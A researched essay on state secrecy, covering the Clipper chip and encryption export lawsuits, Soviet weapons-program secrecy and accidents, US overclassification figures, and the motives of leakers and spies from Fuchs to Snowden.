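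The government also offered an alternative. In 1992 the telephone company AT&T announced an encrypted telephone that used DES, and officials feared that such phones would defeat court-approved wiretaps. On April 16, 1993, the White House proposed a standard for encrypted calls based on the Clipper chip, which ran a secret NSA cipher called Skipjack. Each chip had its own key, and the government would keep a copy, divided between two agencies. With each call, the chip sent a block of data that investigators with both halves of the chip's key could use to recover the key to that call.

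According to the National Research Council, nearly all the written comments the government received opposed the plan. The government adopted the standard anyway in February 1994, but only as a voluntary one. AT&T put Clipper in its telephone, and the Defense Department ordered 750,000 units of a related encryption card. The council found that other companies and customers objected strongly, and that many delayed or refused adoption. With DES, the government had published the cipher and kept only the reasons for its design secret. Clipper's cipher, Skipjack, was classified, so outsiders could not examine it, and this time the government openly planned to keep a way to decrypt messages.

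Later in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, published a flaw in the system. A receiving chip would decrypt a message only if the block of data for investigators passed a 16-bit check, so a random block had one chance in 65,536 of passing. A user could generate random blocks until one passed, then communicate with Skipjack's full protection while investigators received a useless block. Blaze thought the search would take too long for telephone calls but would be practical for e-mail.

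The flaw in the Clipper chip was embarrassing because it harmed only the government. Users' messages were as safe as before, but the chip lost the feature it was made for. The flaw did not cause the public to reject Clipper, since the comments had made that rejection plain months earlier. Clipper failed mainly because the government could adopt a standard without public agreement but could not make people buy it, so it lacked the consent of customers as much as that of researchers.

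### Source code in court

Daniel Bernstein asked the government for permission before he sued it. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had invented an encryption method called Snuffle, which he described in a paper, in source code and later in English instructions. The State Department told him that he needed a license to export any of them. He sued in February 1995, and that June officials conceded that the paper was exempt.

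Bernstein's lawyers argued that source code is speech, because programmers write it for other programmers to read and use it to explain methods precisely, and that a license requirement was therefore a prior restraint. The government answered that it controlled software because of what the software did, regardless of any ideas the code expressed. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech, and in December that the State Department's licensing system was unconstitutional. By then the president had moved control of most encryption exports to the Commerce Department. Patel struck down that department's rules too, in August 1997, but suspended her order while the government appealed.

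In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel upheld her decision by two votes to one. Its opinion, *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), concentrated on procedure. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They faced no deadline once they had referred an application to the president, and no court could review their final decision. The panel held that such "boundless discretion" encourages people to censor themselves even if officials never abuse it. These faults are close to the ones that Tyler's research suggests people resent.

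The victory lasted less than five months. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back to Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict, but in 2003 Patel ruled that he had no standing to sue (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*). Bernstein's *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003) reported that a government lawyer had told the court that officials would not enforce several parts of the new rules.

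Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, said the export rules had made him censor his own work. He challenged them in court and lost in July 1998. The Internet Library's *Peter Junger v. William M. Daley* quotes the judge's view that encryption software is "especially functional rather than expressive". An appeals court unanimously reversed that decision in April 2000. The ACLU's *In Legal First, Federal Appeals Court is Unanimous* quotes Junger's lawyer, who called it the first federal appellate decision to give programming languages First Amendment protection. But the appeals court returned the case to the lower court to consider the new rules.

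Neither lawsuit ended the controls by itself, since no order blocking them took effect nationally and the lasting appellate ruling came three months after the government had relented. The cases did affect the wording of the rules. The December 1996 regulation, probably in response to Patel's ruling in April, stated that the government controlled encryption software for its ability to encrypt, "and not because of any informational or theoretical value".

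Bernstein and Junger were also less defiant than their reputations suggest. Both held back work while they challenged the rules, and MIT Press asked before it published. Zimmermann said he had released PGP only within the United States. The people who most clearly broke the rules were those who sent the software abroad, most of them anonymously.

### Companies that complied

Many software companies obeyed the export rules. They usually preferred to sell one version worldwide, so they often weakened the encryption in their American products too, though no law required it. Until 1996 the usual limit for easy export was a 40-bit key. The National Research Council reported that a single workstation had cracked such a key in about a week. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possibilities, so the same machine would have needed more than 1,200 years.

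Companies complied mainly because they needed licenses, had sales to lose, and were easy for officials to find, as the structural view would predict. Belief in the rules had little to do with it. PGP was free, so its author had no export sales to protect.

Companies fought the rules by lobbying. Congress had ordered the National Research Council's study in the 1994 defense authorization bill, according to Washington Technology's *NRC Recommendations Could Enhance Security* (1996), and the report came out on May 30, 1996. It recommended relaxing the export controls gradually without abolishing them, starting with products that used 56-bit DES. Companies would have to give the government their technical specifications in confidence. The council thought that foreign companies would otherwise take the market, and that the United States would then lose both sales and influence over the encryption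 the world used. In 1996 this was still mainly a forecast, since foreign customers were buying American products despite their weak encryption.

Zimmermann told the Senate a month later that DES was already too weak. He cited a Canadian engineer's design for a $1 million machine that would find a DES key in three and a half hours on average. The council had expected DES to be good enough for most purposes for another decade, but two years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine cracked it.

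### The order of events

| Date | Who acted | Event |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | Programmer | Zimmermann releases PGP |
| April 1993 | Government | The White House announces Clipper |
| January 1996 | Prosecutors | They drop the Zimmermann case |
| April 1996 | Court | Patel rules that source code is speech |
| May 1996 | Advisers | The National Research Council recommends looser controls |
| October to December 1996 | Government | It allows 56-bit exports on conditions and moves most encryption to the Commerce Department |
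| August 1997 | Court | Patel strikes down the new rules, but they stay in force during the appeal |
| May 1999 | Court | An appeals panel upholds Patel |
| September 1999 | Government | It announces exports of any key length to most users |
| January 2000 | Government | The new rules take effect |
| April 2000 | Courts | Junger wins his appeal, and Bernstein's case returns to Patel |
| October 2000 | Government | It loosens the rules further for Europe and eight other countries |

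The change in 1996 was only a small defeat for the government. It accepted the council's figure of 56 bits, but only for companies that committed to building or selling "recoverable" products, which would let officials read messages without the user's knowledge. The council had not asked for this condition. Companies had to renew their permission every six months by showing progress, and the offer would expire at the end of 1998. Officials still wanted the access that the failed Clipper chip was meant to provide, and they now hoped to get it by trading export licenses for companies' cooperation.

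The change in 2000 went much further. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), companies could sell encryption of any strength to private customers in all but a few countries under sanctions, usually after a technical review. Programmers who published source code without charging royalties needed no review and only had to send the bureau a copy or an Internet address.

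### Whether commerce would have won anyway

The government's own explanation for the revisions was mainly commercial. In *Encryption Policy* (2000), the Commerce Department attributed them to market demand, advances in technology and the European Union's plan for a "free-trade zone" in encryption, which could have put American exporters at a disadvantage. Officials showed a draft of the January rule to selected industry groups before publishing it. Most of the 19 public comments that the Bureau of Export Administration listed afterwards came from companies and trade associations, including IBM, Microsoft and Citigroup. However, the government was still defending its rules in court, so it had good reason not to credit the people suing it.

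The government relaxed export controls on computers without programmers having to break the law. The National Research Council quotes William Perry, then deputy secretary of defense, explaining in 1993 that it would be "impractical" to control machines that shops sold to the public. If commercial pressure was enough for computers, it might eventually have been enough for encryption, which companies needed by the late 1990s for buying and selling online.

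But part of the pressure on the government came from the programmers' work. The council advised against banning encryption that lacked a government key, partly because millions of people already used it and could get more from foreign Internet sites that were hard to censor. PGP was one of the best-known such programs. Free software therefore helped make the controls impractical, and Perry thought their impracticality was decisive.

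The special treatment of free source code is harder to explain by commerce alone. The bureau wrote that it made the exemption partly to take account of "open source" development. Companies did not need the exemption to sell finished products, but it gave Bernstein and Junger much of what they wanted, and it came while an appeals court was preparing to rehear Bernstein's case. But some large companies had also begun to use open-source software by then, so they may have wanted the exemption too.

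The companies and programmers who opposed the controls overlapped. The National Association of Manufacturers and RSA Data Security, which had once complained about PGP, joined briefs in the Bernstein appeal, as did Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest. Companies brought political influence, and the programmers brought working software and plaintiffs with a free-speech claim. Commercial pressure probably accounts for most of the loosening of controls on products, and the programmers' efforts for more of the freedom to publish code. If either group had been absent, the controls might well have lasted longer.

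Internal government papers from 1999 would be the best evidence of how much the Bernstein lawsuit mattered. If Justice Department lawyers warned the White House that summer that they expected to lose the rehearing, and officials drafted the source-code exemption in response, the lawsuit had a large effect. If the exemption first appears in a proposal from companies worried about European competitors, commercial pressure mattered more. Historians could also check why European governments were loosening their rules without a similar lawsuit, whether because of their exporters or because programs like PGP had already made the old rules pointless.

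## Whether coercion can replace consent: the Soviet programs

The American government had little power over the programmers who gave away encryption software. The Soviet government employed nearly every scientist in the country, decided who could publish or travel, and under Stalin could imprison or shoot anyone who displeased it. If the structural view is right that employers, law and force can keep secrets without consent, they should have done so there. Soviet officials did hide some enormous secrets for decades. But many of the scientists who kept those secrets also believed in the work, so the Soviet record is an imperfect test of whether coercion can replace consent.

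### Prison laboratories and closed cities

In 1930 the secret police began forcing engineers convicted of "wrecking", or sabotage, to work in prison design bureaus, which became known as sharashki. Inmates lived much better than prisoners in ordinary camps and escaped hard labor. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev worked in one, as did Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space program. In the early 1930s the police also held about 19 specialists in plague and tularemia at a former convent in Suzdal and made them work on biological weapons.

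The leading physicists who built the Soviet atomic bomb lived in closed cities, though they were not prisoners. Prisoners built the best known of these cities, Arzamas-16, in an old monastery town about 500 kilometers from Moscow. Barbed wire surrounded it, and it did not appear on any map. Andrei Sakharov, the main designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, recalled in a passage on the website sakharov.space that he spent 19 years there "not speaking hardly with anyone, even with relatives, and almost never leaving".

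Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's police chief, took charge of the bomb project in late 1944. The historian David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, described Beria's methods in *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018). An official known as "Beria's representative" watched over each nuclear plant. At a banquet, one of these officials told Yuli Khariton, the scientific head of Arzamas-16, that he received many letters denouncing Khariton but believed none of them. Scientists later told a story that Beria had listed the punishment each would get if the first test failed. Holloway doubts that the list existed, but thinks the story shows how the scientists understood their position.

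Relatives were also at risk. A secret-police order of 1937 sent the wives of condemned "traitors" to camps for at least five years. Later penalties were milder. *Secrecy and State Capacity* (Harrison 2017) describes a 1972 list of 79 people in one Lithuanian city who held senior posts although the KGB, by then the secret police, had compromising evidence about them. Only three of the 128 items of evidence concerned recent behavior. Most of the others concerned family background, relatives' conduct or things the person had done at least twenty years earlier. Since having relatives who had fled abroad counted against people, a scientist who defected could expect to damage the careers of family members at home.

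### Kyshtym and Sverdlovsk

On September 29, 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a plutonium plant in the Urals, after its cooling system failed. The accident is named after the nearby town of Kyshtym. According to Thomas Rabl's account for the Environment & Society Portal, fallout settled on an area where 270,000 people lived. The government evacuated and demolished more than 20 villages without explaining why. Local people could guess, but the government did not admit the accident until 1989.

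The Western public first heard of the accident in November 1976 from the biologist Zhores Medvedev, who had lost his Soviet citizenship while visiting Britain. He mentioned it in *Two decades of dissidence* (1976), an article about scientists' political opposition, apparently without realizing that it was news. Western experts scoffed. According to a Los Alamos study quoted in Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019), it was more probable that rumor had embellished "a series of relatively minor incidents". When British nuclear officials also doubted him, Medvedev wrote a book that, according to The New York Review of Books, proved that a major accident had happened. He relied largely on papers that the censors had let through, in which Soviet ecologists described contaminated lakes and animals without saying how the contamination got there.

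Soviet coercion was not the only reason the Kyshtym accident stayed secret. In *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), an internal memo, CIA officials advised against publishing what they knew, partly because Americans were arguing about nuclear safety and waste. Rabl writes that the CIA had a clear picture by 1960 and kept quiet to protect the American nuclear industry's image. This overstates what the agency understood, since the 1978 memo still described an explosion in a waste store as "a scientifically incredible event".

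The second secret, an anthrax leak, came out faster. In April 1979 spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, also in the Urals, and killed at least 68 people. Officials blamed tainted meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Russian émigré publications reported an outbreak within a year, and in March 1980 the United States publicly asked for an explanation, but several Western scientists found the meat story plausible. The official story lasted until May 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the regional party chief in 1979, acknowledged the military's responsibility. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped where the victims had been and showed that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had stayed silent for years without accepting the official story. They had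 secretly kept tissue samples, missed by the KGB, that could disprove it.

### Patriotism, privilege and fear among the bomb physicists

Stalin responded to Hiroshima by making the bomb an urgent priority. The war in Europe had ended only about three months earlier, and Germany's invasion had killed some 27 million Soviet citizens. Holloway interviewed several of the physicists and, according to a summary in Weapons and Warfare, found that they feared the camps but also loved their country and saw the project as a continuation of the war. Many disliked Stalin's system but felt unable to change it. Sakharov wrote that he and his colleagues "were possessed by a true war psychology". He believed that the Soviet Union needed to deter the United States and that the world was safer with more than one nuclear power.

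People tend to flatter themselves in memoirs and late interviews, and patriotism is a more dignified motive than fear. But Sakharov was the government's most famous critic when he wrote his memoirs, so he had no reason to exaggerate how popular its weapons program was.

Scientists also had some room to refuse. Sakharov twice turned down invitations to work on the atomic bomb before his superiors assigned him to the hydrogen bomb in 1948. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa withdrew from the committee that supervised the project after telling Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who couldn't read the score. According to Medvedev, Kapitsa lost his job for refusing but was not killed. Holloway says others declined privately, though criticizing the project in public would have been dangerous.

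Those who joined lived well. By 1969 Sakharov had saved 139,000 rubles, more than an ordinary person would earn in a century, and he gave it all away. At Arzamas-16 he and his colleagues discussed politics quite freely and read Western journals. Their usefulness also protected them. When Lev Altshuler, a physicist there, got into trouble for defending genetics, which Stalin's favored biologists had suppressed, Beria asked Khariton, "You really need him?" Khariton said yes, and Altshuler stayed. But the protection had limits. The American Institute of Physics' *Quantum Cosmology and Personal Responsibility* recounts that the mathematician Mates Agrest lost his post mainly because he openly practiced Judaism.

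These privileges make it hard to separate reward from threat, because someone who displeased Beria stood to lose a comfortable life as well as his freedom. They also suggest that Beria did not think fear alone was enough. He distrusted the scientists so much that he once asked how he could be sure that a piece of plutonium was real, yet Sakharov remembered him treating them with respect.

### Four scientists who spoke out

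Sakharov began to lose faith over the fallout from weapons tests. In 1958 he estimated that even a "clean" one-megaton bomb would eventually kill 6,600 people. Nikita Khrushchev, then the Soviet leader, approved its publication because he had just suspended testing. When Sakharov tried to stop later tests, Khrushchev told him to leave politics to those who understood it. In 1967 officials refused to let him publish an article on missile defense. After he defended imprisoned dissidents that year, they cut his pay by nearly half, according to Time's *Sakharov*. In 1968 he let an essay on nuclear war and intellectual freedom circulate underground, knowing it might reach the West. The *New York Times* printed it, and he lost access to Arzamas-16.

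Weaker coercion made this possible, since a dissident under Stalin would probably not have survived to write a second letter. But it doesn't explain why Sakharov gave up his position while nearly all of his colleagues kept theirs. He did so because he had lost belief in the government, yet he went on protecting its weapons secrets. He wrote in his memoirs that he would not discuss some of his work because he still felt bound by the promise of secrecy he had made in 1948. He evidently thought the designs were dangerous no matter who owned them. His case supports the view that scientists keep quiet more because they think secrecy is justified than because they trust officials.

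The biological weapons program was illegal under a treaty that took effect in 1975, and the government hid it within a network of nominally civilian institutes called Biopreparat. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a business trip to Paris in October 1989. He revealed a program much larger than Western agencies had suspected, and later said the work had horrified him. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in his book *Biohazard* that he had believed the United States had a similar program. In December 1991 he toured American sites and found nothing of the kind. The Soviet Union dissolved that same month, and in 1992 he moved to the United States. Within about a year, Alibek had stopped believing in an American program, his employer had lost its power over him, and he had become free to leave the country, so it is impossible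 to tell which change mattered most in his decision to leave.

Vil Mirzayanov spoke out while living in Russia. He was a chemist at a Moscow institute that developed nerve agents, and his job was to make sure no traces escaped that foreign spies could detect. In 1991 and 1992 he told newspapers that Russia was still developing a new class of these weapons while negotiating a treaty to ban them. The police arrested him in October 1992, and prosecutors dropped the case in 1994 after protests in Russia and abroad. He had concluded that officials were lying, the kind of motive the consent view predicts. But he acted only when independent newspapers could print his account and the penalty was no longer likely to be death or a labor camp.

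Biopreparat's long secrecy is evidence against the consent view. The program was founded in the early 1970s, and no scientist of Pasechnik's rank is known to have exposed it before 1989. Suppose 5,000 of its tens of thousands of employees understood its purpose, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it in a given year. About five people would have talked every year, or some 80 before Pasechnik. Many employees must have had doubts in that time, unless selection and compartmentalization were remarkably thorough. Coercion, including the near impossibility of travel, probably kept the doubters quiet.

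### What coercion cost the research

Igor Kurchatov, the scientific leader of the atomic project, received reports from Soviet spies in the American program but couldn't tell most of his colleagues about them. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), he suggested promising ideas at seminars and let physicists work them out for themselves. They credited him with extraordinary intuition. Beria suspected that the spies' reports were a trap, so the repeated work was useful as an independent check. But some of the physicists learned only decades later that others had made their discoveries first.

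Duplication could even help. In 1948 the government set up two groups to study a hydrogen bomb, and Holloway says only one saw the intelligence on an American design. That design turned out to be a dead end. Sakharov belonged to the other group and soon thought of a different design, which worked when the Soviet Union tested it in 1953.

Isolation did more obvious harm in medicine. In 1946 a Soviet medical official gave American colleagues samples of an experimental cancer treatment and a manuscript by its developers, Nina Klyueva and Grigory Roskin. *The ‘KR’ case* describes their "trial of honour" the following June for unpatriotic conduct. Work on the drug later languished. The drug might have failed anyway, but foreign laboratories could have found that out sooner.

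The worst effect of secrecy was that errors went uncorrected. Medvedev wrote that nuclear scientists had often warned about the way Mayak stored its waste and that nobody took them seriously. The plant had already dumped waste into a river that villagers used, and between 1948 and 1958 more than 17,000 of its workers received excessive doses of radiation. After the explosion, doctors did not know how to treat the patients. The ban on genetics, which was ideological, was partly to blame. But if the accident had been public, foreign experts would have offered advice, and if residents had known about the waste in the river, they could have demanded a change.

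Stricter penalties also wasted effort. In 1947 Stalin made even careless disclosure a serious crime. Each labor camp's existence was secret, so a commandant could now go to prison for ordering food or paying a bill. Harrison found that frightened officials spent years writing to one another for protection and never solved the problem. In the KGB's Lithuanian archive, at least a third of the files from 1954 to 1982 existed only to keep track of secret paperwork. By the 1980s the military budget was so well hidden that apparently not even Mikhail Gorbachev could find out what it was.

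Despite all this, the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after Hiroshima. Its government gave the project unlimited money, so the project could afford a great deal of waste.

### How far a democracy could copy it

Coercion worked best as a substitute for consent in the biological program, where it kept a large illegal enterprise hidden for about 15 years. It needed closed borders, a censored press and a single employer, and the secrets came out within three years of those weakening. Scientists in the bomb program kept its secrets partly out of conviction, so the same fences and informers might have worked less well on people who thought the bomb unnecessary.

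Democracies have used some of the same controls as the Soviet programs. Wartime Los Alamos had guards, censored mail and undercover agents, but Edward Condon and Joseph Rotblat could still resign. A democratic government can't forbid its scientists to emigrate or punish their relatives, and it would struggle to stop newspapers from printing what they said. Technology has changed too. Harrison points out that Soviet secrets were on paper, which is slow to copy, and that the state kept early computers away from anyone it didn't trust. Russia still relies on fear. The Moscow Times' *Leading Russian Physicist Charged With Treason Dies of Cancer* (2021) reports that Viktor Kudryavtsev was one of a growing number of scientists there accused of passing secrets abroad. The increase could mean that more scientists are passing secrets or only that the police are more suspicious.

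Secrecy has also hidden much of the evidence about how well it worked. Historians know the KGB's clearance system only from Lithuania in the 1960s and 1970s, and Russia has never opened its main military biological laboratories to outside inspectors. The most useful records would be KGB files on weapons scientists who objected in private and kept quiet. If there were many such scientists, secrecy depended mainly on fear. If informers heard few objections over decades, the scientists may have accepted secrecy more willingly than outsiders assumed, though people who suspect that a colleague is an informer don't say what they think.

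## Whether excessive secrecy leads insiders to break it

A democracy lacks the Soviet Union's powers of coercion, so it depends more on insiders taking secrecy seriously. Critics of American classification have long argued that officials undermine this by classifying too much. Employees who keep seeing harmless documents marked secret, they argue, stop believing that the marking signals danger and so disclose more. Justice Potter Stewart made this argument in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Pentagon Papers case. He wrote that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified", and that the cynical and the careless would come to disregard the system.

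### How much the government classifies

In 1970 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, studied secrecy in military research. The physicist Frederick Seitz chaired it, and Edward Teller was a member. The task force thought the Pentagon could cut the amount of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90 percent. It doubted that most secrets would last even five years before others discovered or stole them. Its members had spent much of their careers in secret research, which made them hard to dismiss as hostile outsiders.

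Later insiders made similar guesses. In 2004 Carol Haave, a Pentagon official responsible for security, told Congress that perhaps half of classified information didn't need to be classified. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, said three-quarters of the classified material he had read didn't need to be. None of these estimates came from a random sample, and careful readers can disagree about whether a document is harmless.

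The official counts are more precise but harder to interpret. They distinguish original decisions, in which one of a small number of authorized officials first decides that something is secret, from derivative decisions, in which anyone with a clearance carries that marking over to a new document that uses the same information. Original decisions have fallen sharply. The Information Security Oversight Office's *FY 1987 Report to the President* gives 2,030,770 for that year, while Price (2015), in *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President (FY2014)*, gives 46,800 for 2014. The number reached a record low of about 39,000 in 2016. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) thought this probably reflected a real reduction in secrecy, but warned that the count gives trivial and momentous secrets equal weight.

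Derivative decisions, by contrast, rose for most of this period. The government made about 3.6 million original and derivative decisions combined in 1995, and 77.5 million derivative decisions alone in 2014. Part of the increase came from counting e-mails and other electronic records. The Information Security Oversight Office's *2017 Report to the President* reported 49 million derivative decisions, 58,501 original decisions and $18.39 billion in government spending on the classification system, $1.5 billion more than the year before.

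There is no newer total. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026), the Information Security Oversight Office stopped publishing government-wide counts after 2017 because the agencies' figures were so poor. The office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) shows that they are still poor. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024, and the office couldn't tell whether spending or bookkeeping had changed. One agency reported creating hundreds of classified documents, but most of them were e-mail replies and forwards.

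Inspectors examined 161 classified documents that year and found errors in 34 percent. The most common error was a missing list of sources, so the figure measures sloppiness more than overclassification. Particular records are better evidence of excessive secrecy. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes a 7,000-word summary of what presidential intelligence briefings had said about al-Qaeda before the September 11 attacks. The commission that wrote the summary wanted it released, but it was still secret more than two decades later.

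### Why officials overclassify

An official who releases something harmful may lose a job or a clearance, but will probably never hear about withholding something harmless. If an official thinks a document has a 1 percent chance of doing damage, the public might still gain from reading it. But the official would be blamed if it did damage and get no credit if it didn't, so the safe choice for the official is to classify it.

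On paper, the rules are more balanced. Under the 2009 executive order, officials must not classify information to hide embarrassment or when they have significant doubt about the need, and they can be penalized for classifying improperly. But the Moynihan Commission, created by Congress to study government secrecy and chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, had already found in its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* (1997) that accountability in the system "barely exists".

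Employees may formally challenge a classification marking, but few do. They made 721 challenges in 2017, about one for every 5,500 people with clearances. The Defense Department accounted for 677, and the six largest intelligence agencies for three. Reviewers upheld the classification in 88 percent of cases and overturned all or part of it in 8 percent. Most markings may be correct, but the small number of challenges is a poor measure of how many markings deserve one, because an employee who challenges a supervisor's decision risks annoying the supervisor and gains little from winning.

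Some overclassification comes from confusion rather than caution. Agencies write guides that tell employees what to mark and at what level. Inspectors reviewed nine guides in 2024 and found problems with eight. Three gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the reader. Another agency had an adequate guide, but none of the employees inspectors interviewed used it, and some didn't know it existed. A person without clear instructions will tend to copy the marking on the previous document.

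### Whether employees lose respect for the marking

The Moynihan Commission wrote that many people inside the government no longer trusted the system, and that it had become "almost routine" for officials of unquestioned loyalty to reveal secrets to win policy disputes. This supports the first step, that insiders lose respect for the system, because these were loyal officials who knew the material. But the claim is the commission's judgment rather than a survey finding, and officials may leak simply because leaking helps them win.

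Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, a study for the Defense Department, argues that overclassification could weaken respect for classification. When people find that supposedly sensitive information is publicly available, or is office gossip or cover for a bad decision, they lose faith in the system and find leaks easier to justify. The argument is plausible, but Herbig did not test it.

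Overclassification may erode researchers' goodwill toward a government without making anyone leak. The 1970 task force reported that laboratories doing highly classified work were finding it harder to recruit the most brilliant people. One member predicted that if the trend continued, American weapons research would be little better than mediocre within a decade. But the Vietnam War had also made military work unpopular at universities, so secrecy was not the only reason recruits stayed away. Long exposure can also make researchers more accepting of secrecy. Quist writes that during the Second World War many American scientists became accustomed to the classification of their research, including some basic research, although it contradicted everything they had been used to.

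If employees take markings less seriously, carelessness should be the first sign. According to ExecutiveGov, a congressional watchdog reported that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had documented 815 security violations at contractors' facilities, based on more than 4,600 reviews in fiscal 2025. Nearly 60 percent were "data spills", in which classified information ended up on an unclassified system. People who consider most of the material harmless may well handle it carelessly, but even those who respect every marking will make mistakes if enough documents are marked.

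### Fuchs and Hall

Stewart warned about cynical and careless people, but some of the most damaging disclosures came from people who were neither. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had fled to Britain, passed secrets to the Soviet Union from 1941 to 1949. While at Los Alamos, he supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. When he confessed in January 1950, he said he had had "complete confidence in Russian policy" and had believed the Western Allies were deliberately letting Germany and the Soviet Union destroy each other. He is not known to have raised any objection with his superiors.

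According to Williams, in *The Fuchs Case*, Fuchs was known to be a communist before he reached England. Officials gave him access anyway, presumably because the project needed physicists. American codebreakers identified him in 1949 by decoding wartime Soviet messages, one of which contained a report he had written on work at Los Alamos. The security services had to get him to confess because they wanted to hide the decoding from the Soviet Union.

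Theodore Hall was 19 when he approached Soviet agents in New York in 1944, while on leave from Los Alamos. He gave them information on the implosion method used in the plutonium bomb. In a statement more than fifty years later, he said he had feared what an American monopoly on atomic weapons might lead to if a depression followed the war. There is no record that he raised this worry with anyone in authority. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but the evidence against him came from decoded Soviet messages that the government would not reveal in court, and he was never charged.

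Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall gave away the design of the bomb because they understood how important it was and disagreed with their governments about who should have it. Niels Bohr also objected to hiding the bomb from an ally and had a similar worry about nations competing in secret, but he took his concerns to Roosevelt and broke no rules. Marking fewer documents secret at Los Alamos would probably not have changed what any of the three did.

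### Ellsberg, Vanunu and Snowden

Daniel Ellsberg worked on the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of American involvement in Vietnam. The National Constitution Center's *New York Times Co. v. United States* recounts that he photographed thousands of pages and sent them to a reporter. He had come to believe that several presidents had misled the public, and he hoped the truth would help end the war. He first offered copies to members of Congress, including Senators J. William Fulbright and George McGovern, who did not release them. He held back the volumes on peace negotiations because he didn't want to interfere with diplomacy.

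Rudenstine notes that the study was marked "Top Secret-Sensitive". Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's case for blocking publication, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication. He had concluded that people who classify documents worry mainly about embarrassment. This leak fits the claim that excessive secrecy provokes disclosure better than any other famous leak, because the secret was a history that the government's own lawyer later thought harmless.

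Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear plant near Dimona, secretly photographed the inside of the plant before he lost his job in 1985. In October 1986 the *Sunday Times* of London used his pictures and descriptions to estimate that Israel had 100 to 200 nuclear weapons. Vanunu opposed nuclear weapons and said that Israelis and the rest of the world had a right to know about Israel's. He is not known to have complained through official channels, and it is hard to see what a complaint would have achieved, since the government would not publicly admit that it had such weapons. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome before the article appeared, and he served 18 years in prison.

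Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large number of documents in 2013. They described the agency's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, its surveillance abroad and its apparent weakening of an encryption standard. He said his only motive was "to inform the public as to that which is done in their name". He also said he had raised concerns with colleagues and superiors. The NSA released a single e-mail, in which he asked whether executive orders could override laws, but the House intelligence committee concluded in 2016 that he had not used the official channels for complaints.

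Snowden described James Clapper's Senate testimony in March 2013 as a breaking point. Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had said that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. But the House committee found that Snowden had begun copying documents in bulk about eight months earlier. The testimony may have confirmed a distrust Snowden already felt, or he may have chosen it afterwards as the best justification.

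Ellsberg and Snowden both said that officials had deceived the public, which is the motive the consent view predicts. They objected mainly to particular secrets that they thought hid conduct voters should be able to judge, not to the number of harmless papers kept secret. "Excessive secrecy" can therefore mean either a huge quantity of trivial secrets or a few important ones that officials have no right to keep. Declassifying old manuals and meeting notes would reduce the first kind without affecting the programs that Snowden objected to.

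### Motives across two hundred cases

Famous leakers are a poor sample of people who disclose secrets, because they explain themselves to reporters. Herbig used published sources to study 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offenses from 1947 to 2015. She included people who passed secrets to the press and, in the later years, some who stole commercial technology. The table gives each person's only or main motive.

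| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 102 |
| Loyalty to another country or cause | 15 | 13 | 24 | 52 |
| Resentment, usually about work | 12 | 5 | 10 | 27 |
| Wish to please someone | 5 | 7 | 7 | 19 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Thrills | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Recognition | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Almost half of the offenders in the study acted mainly for money. Money was the main motive for 63 percent of offenders in the 1980s and 37 percent after 1990. The list of motives has no category for objecting to government secrecy, so a leaker with that motive would have to appear under loyalty to a cause, resentment or something else, and the study can't show how many people acted on conscience. It does show that most known offenders had ordinary selfish or personal reasons that better classification rules would not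 remove.

Only seven of the 209 leaked secrets to the press or an advocacy group. Snowden is not among them because no court has tried him. The leakers' reasons varied. Shamai Leibowitz, an FBI translator, gave a blogger about 200 pages of transcripts from wiretaps on the Israeli embassy because he feared that Israel would attack Iran. Matthew Diaz, a Navy lawyer, sent the names of the detainees at Guantanamo Bay to a legal rights group.

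Stephen Kim, an expert on North Korea from the Livermore laboratory who was working at the State Department, did not leak for a cause. A Fox News reporter published the main points of a secret CIA report on the day 95 analysts received it. Kim told investigators that the reporter had praised his expertise, and that "maybe it was my vanity". He later signed a statement saying he was not a whistleblower. Jack Teixeira, a young member of the Air National Guard who posted secret documents in an online chat group in 2022 and 2023, seems to have wanted mainly to impress his friends.

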